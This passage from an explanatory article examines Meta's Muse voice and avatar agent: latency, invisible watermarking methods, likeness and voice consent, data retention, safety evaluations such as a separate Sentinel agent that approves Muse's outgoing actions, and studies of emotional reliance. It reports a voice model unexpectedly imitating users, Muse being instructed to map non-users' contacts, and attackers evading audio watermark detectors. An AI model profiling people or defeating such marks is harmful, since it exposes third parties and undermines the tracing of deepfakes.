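Muse could save time by keeping the browser open between requests, or by starting a search while the user is still describing the trip. But if Meta suspends idle virtual machines to save money, the first task of a call would have to wait for the machine to start again. Neither Axios nor Meta's launch announcement describes how Meta manages these virtual machines.

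Some questions take a while to answer even when the model doesn't use a tool. If a user asks which of two job offers is better and the model generates 500 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second, the reasoning takes five seconds.

Purchases take longest because Muse has to wait for the user's approval. A user who wants to compare two hotels first may take several minutes, and better models will not shorten that wait. Once the user approves, Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates a single-use card number for the transaction, according to Meta.

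## Watermarks, likenesses and recordings of users

Video generated by Muse Realtime Avatar carries an invisible watermark for tracing its origin, according to 智东西's account of Meta's technical post. Users posted recordings of their calls within hours of the release. If the character in a recording looks like a real person, viewers may mistake it for genuine footage. A watermark spread across the whole picture is much harder to remove than a caption, which anyone can crop out.

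智东西 mentions the watermark on the video but does not say whether Meta also watermarks the audio. A recording of a voice-only call would be traceable only if the audio had its own watermark.

### Content Seal

智东西 doesn't name the watermarking system used in Muse calls, but it may be a version of Content Seal, which Meta introduced in July 2026 for pictures made with Muse Image. Meta said that Content Seal survived cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, and that it would extend the system to video "soon", which fits the timing of Muse calls. Meta also previewed a tool for checking whether an image carries the mark. Its description of the tool covers only images, so a journalist who receives a suspicious recording of a call may have to ask Meta to check it.

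An invisible mark is also little help to a viewer who doesn't think to check for it. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* raises this problem under the European Union's AI Act, which requires clear labels on deepfakes of real people. It is unclear whether a mark that only software can read meets that requirement. The same question would apply to Muse Voice if Meta launched it in Europe and let users choose realistic human characters.

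### How an invisible watermark works

The simplest watermark is a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The embedder adds each number to its pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 255, so the change is too small to see.

To find the mark, the detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by the pattern's value at that pixel and adds up the results. The positive and negative results mostly cancel in an unmarked picture, but the mark adds an extra 1 at every pixel, because (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1. One frame of Muse's video has 344,064 pixels, so the mark adds 344,064 to the total. If brightness typically differs from the average by 40 levels, the total for an unmarked frame is usually within about 40 × √344,064 ≈ 23,500 of zero, and the amount the mark adds is nearly 15 times that.

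This simple pattern fails if someone crops or resizes the picture, because the pixels no longer line up with it. Newer systems therefore train two neural networks together. Meta's researchers published one called Video Seal, which heise online's *Meta FAIR* describes as invisible to the eye but robust against common edits such as cropping. Fernandez and colleagues (2024) explain the training in *Video Seal*. An embedder hides a message m, a string of bits, in a picture x to produce a marked picture y. The training software then damages y by cropping, resizing or compressing it, and an extractor tries to recover the message from what is left. In simplified form, the two networks learn to minimize

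Loss = λ × (visible difference between x and y) + (errors in the recovered message)

The developer chooses λ. A high value makes the mark harder to see but easier to destroy, and a low value does the reverse.

The extractor can detect a watermark without recovering every bit. Video Seal's first version hid 96 bits. An unmarked video would match at least 72 of them by chance only about once in two million tries, so 72 matches are strong evidence of a mark. Identifying which user made a clip is harder. If Meta gave each of a million users a different message and checked clips against all of them, the same threshold would produce a false match for roughly four in ten unmarked clips. Meta would need a stricter threshold or a longer message. 智东西 doesn't specify whether "origin" means Meta's system or a particular account.

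Meta's researchers developed AudioSeal, a method for watermarking audio, which San Roman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. Its detector estimates whether a mark is present at each of 16,000 points per second, so it can find a few generated words inside a real recording. Heikkilä (2024) reported in *Meta has created a way to watermark AI-generated speech*, an MIT Technology Review article, that AudioSeal detected marks with 90% to 100% accuracy in the researchers' tests. The researchers found that attackers who have the detector can keep adjusting the sound until the detector no longer finds the mark. This gives Meta a reason to keep its detectors on its own servers, even if it lets the public submit files for checking.

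Video Seal and AudioSeal show that Meta has suitable methods. Neither 智东西's story nor Meta's July post confirms that Muse uses them.

### Marking a live call

The embedder has very little time in a live call, and any time it spends marking the first frames delays the reply. Video Seal can save work by computing the mark for one frame and reusing it on the next few. If it computed one mark for every four frames, it would run about six times per second in a Muse call instead of 25.

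Compression is harder to plan for, because the server may have to compress the video more heavily whenever the connection gets worse during a call, and compression removes the kind of faint detail that carries a watermark. Someone marking a finished film can compress it, check that the mark is still readable and strengthen it if necessary. During a call, the user would already have seen the frames by the time a check found the mark too weak.

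The extractor can make up for some of this damage by combining frames. Suppose it reads a bit correctly in 60% of frames. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over one second of video gets the bit right about 85% of the time, and a vote over five seconds about 99%. Errors in neighboring frames tend to be similar, so the real improvement would be smaller, and a two-second clip could still be hard to trace.

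Meta claims that Content Seal survives screenshots, which is encouraging for screen recordings, but the claim is about still pictures. A recording of a call may also show the character at a much smaller size. 智东西 describes one in which the character appeared as a round portrait. A circle 150 pixels across contains about 17,700 pixels, so the simple mark above would be only 3.3 times the usual background total instead of 15, even if shrinking the picture didn't weaken it. Social networks usually compress a video again when someone uploads it, and filming the screen with another phone would add glare and a tilted angle.

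### Whose face and voice

The round portrait was Rem, a blue-haired anime character whom a user on X had chosen as the look of their Muse. In the user's recording, the character's mouth moved during the conversation. At least one recognizable fictional character therefore got past whatever checks Meta had on the first day, but this doesn't show that Meta permits such characters or that a real person's face would get through.

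Fictional characters and real people raise different legal problems. Copyright usually protects a character such as Rem, and the owner may object to its use. In the United States, state privacy and publicity laws protect real people, mainly against commercial uses of their identity. A filter that compares faces with celebrity photographs would miss Rem, and a list of copyrighted characters wouldn't protect a user's former partner.

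IT之家 reports that users can choose a person as their character, but doesn't explain whether that includes a real person or how Meta would check for consent. To prevent people from being depicted without consent, developers can block requests that name a celebrity, reject uploaded photos of recognizable people, or require the person depicted to record a short video first, as OpenAI did in 2025 when its Sora app let users appear in generated videos.

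Meta took a looser approach to permission when it released Muse Image. Users could type the name of a public Instagram account, and the model would use the photos posted there to make new pictures of the account's owner. The Decoder reported that the feature was on by default and that people who opted out couldn't get existing pictures deleted. Meta was therefore treating people as having given permission if they hadn't changed a setting, which they may never have heard of. The article doesn't connect the feature with Muse's avatars.

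Rules against impersonation also have to be enforced. In August 2025, Horwitz reported in the Reuters investigation *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of chatbots imitating celebrities. Meta said its rules prohibited direct impersonation, and it removed about a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published the investigation.

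Voices are easier to control while users can only pick from a list, because Meta can get each speaker's consent in advance. Letting users create voices from descriptions, as Zuckerberg promised at Connect, would make control harder, because a user could closely describe a famous actor without naming them. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a US appeals court held that an advertiser could be liable for hiring a singer to imitate Bette Midler's distinctive voice, even though it had not used a recording of her.

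A voice model can also copy someone's voice by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in which the model began to speak in a voice like the user's. A model that takes in speech directly has the user's voice in its input, much as it has its own earlier speech. OpenAI added a program that stops the conversation if the output differs from the approved voice, and reported that it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Muse Realtime Voice would face the same risk if it takes in the user's audio directly.

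### Recordings, transcripts and memory

When it launched Muse in September, Meta said that users could opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI models. It also said that Muse doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems and that users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Meta made these promises eight weeks before it released voice calls, and it didn't distinguish between recordings, transcripts and typed messages. A user who tells Muse to forget a remark about a medical test would expect it to stop mentioning the test, but it's unclear from the promise whether Meta would also delete any recording of the remark.

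Meta's rules for its older assistant, Meta AI, are more specific. In *AI GLASSES LEGAL*, a set of answers for owners of its smart glasses, Meta says it stores voice recordings and transcripts by default to improve its products, including by training its speech technology. Trained reviewers process some of this data, and users can delete their recordings and transcripts in the app. For its Quest headsets, Meta keeps stored recordings and transcripts for up to one year unless the user deletes them sooner. When its systems detect an accidental activation, they delete the recording within 90 days. Meta also changes the pitch of recordings before people review them, which makes the speaker harder to recognize but doesn't hide a spoken name or address. These rules don't apply to Muse, but they show what Meta has considered acceptable for similar recordings.

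Meta also announced a Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026. It would encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta couldn't read them. Because a voice model can't respond to encrypted audio, Meta would have to run the realtime models inside the protected environment or send audio from live calls to other servers with equivalent protection.

These choices can also affect people who have never used Muse. In October, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported on internal instructions for Muse to map users and their contacts, including contacts who don't use Muse, and to share anonymized insights across its system. An agent needs information about contacts to suggest inviting a friend, as Muse does in Meta's kitchen video. Calls could add details that nobody typed, since a user might discuss a sister's divorce while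 walking or put Muse on speaker in a room where other people are talking.

Camera input will matter more when Muse reaches Meta's glasses. According to 智东西, Muse will be able to act on products, flyers and lists captured by the glasses' camera. These pictures can easily include passersby.

The minimum age of 18 that ABC News reported dates from before Meta added voice. A cartoon character that talks and dances may well attract younger users, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well Meta checks ages.

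### Safety evaluations

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* evaluates Muse Spark, the general model that powered Muse at launch. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and concludes that the remaining risks of using the model in Meta AI were acceptable. It also discusses content safety and general behavior. These results are relevant to Muse Voice if Muse Spark composes or checks the answers, but they don't show whether the realtime models might copy a user's voice or generate a disturbing face.

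In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) set out to explain how the Muse agent works and how far people can trust it. Sheasha, a Meta vice president, published the post on September 8, two weeks before Meta showed the realtime models. One protection is a second AI agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Sentinel could stop an email that Muse tries to send after mishearing its user, if it recognizes the mistake. It is less clearly a safeguard against a harmful remark spoken in a reassuring voice.

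OpenAI published a more specific evaluation in its system card for GPT-4o. It tested whether the model would identify people from their voices, and reported that further training raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. An evaluation of Muse Voice could also test the avatar, such as whether it smiles while the user describes a death.

### Emotional reliance

The best experiment on voice so far is a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, with about 327 people in each group. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people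 and emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot.

At first, people who used a voice chatbot seemed slightly less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. People who used the chatbot more each day, in any form, tended to be lonelier and more dependent. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

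The trial didn't include an animated face. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) combined 25 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of the Inclusion and Realism of Human-like Faces on User Experiences in Interfaces*. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in people's responses, and it affected their opinions more than their behavior. Those faces were far cruder than Muse's, and the experiments weren't designed to measure attachment over weeks.

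How a model talks to its user may matter more than the medium. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user, in randomized trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

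Users may become dependent even on an agent that books tables and writes emails. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy users assigned to non-personal conversations were more dependent than heavy users assigned to open-ended ones. Muse also remembers its user, makes unprompted suggestions and can look like a favorite character, and the trial did not test these features together. 智东西 infers from the design that Meta wants to add a sense of companionship to everyday errands.

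Most people may use Muse Voice too briefly for any of this to matter. Trial participants averaged about five minutes a day, but the heavy user quoted by 智东西 sometimes talked to Muse for more than an hour.
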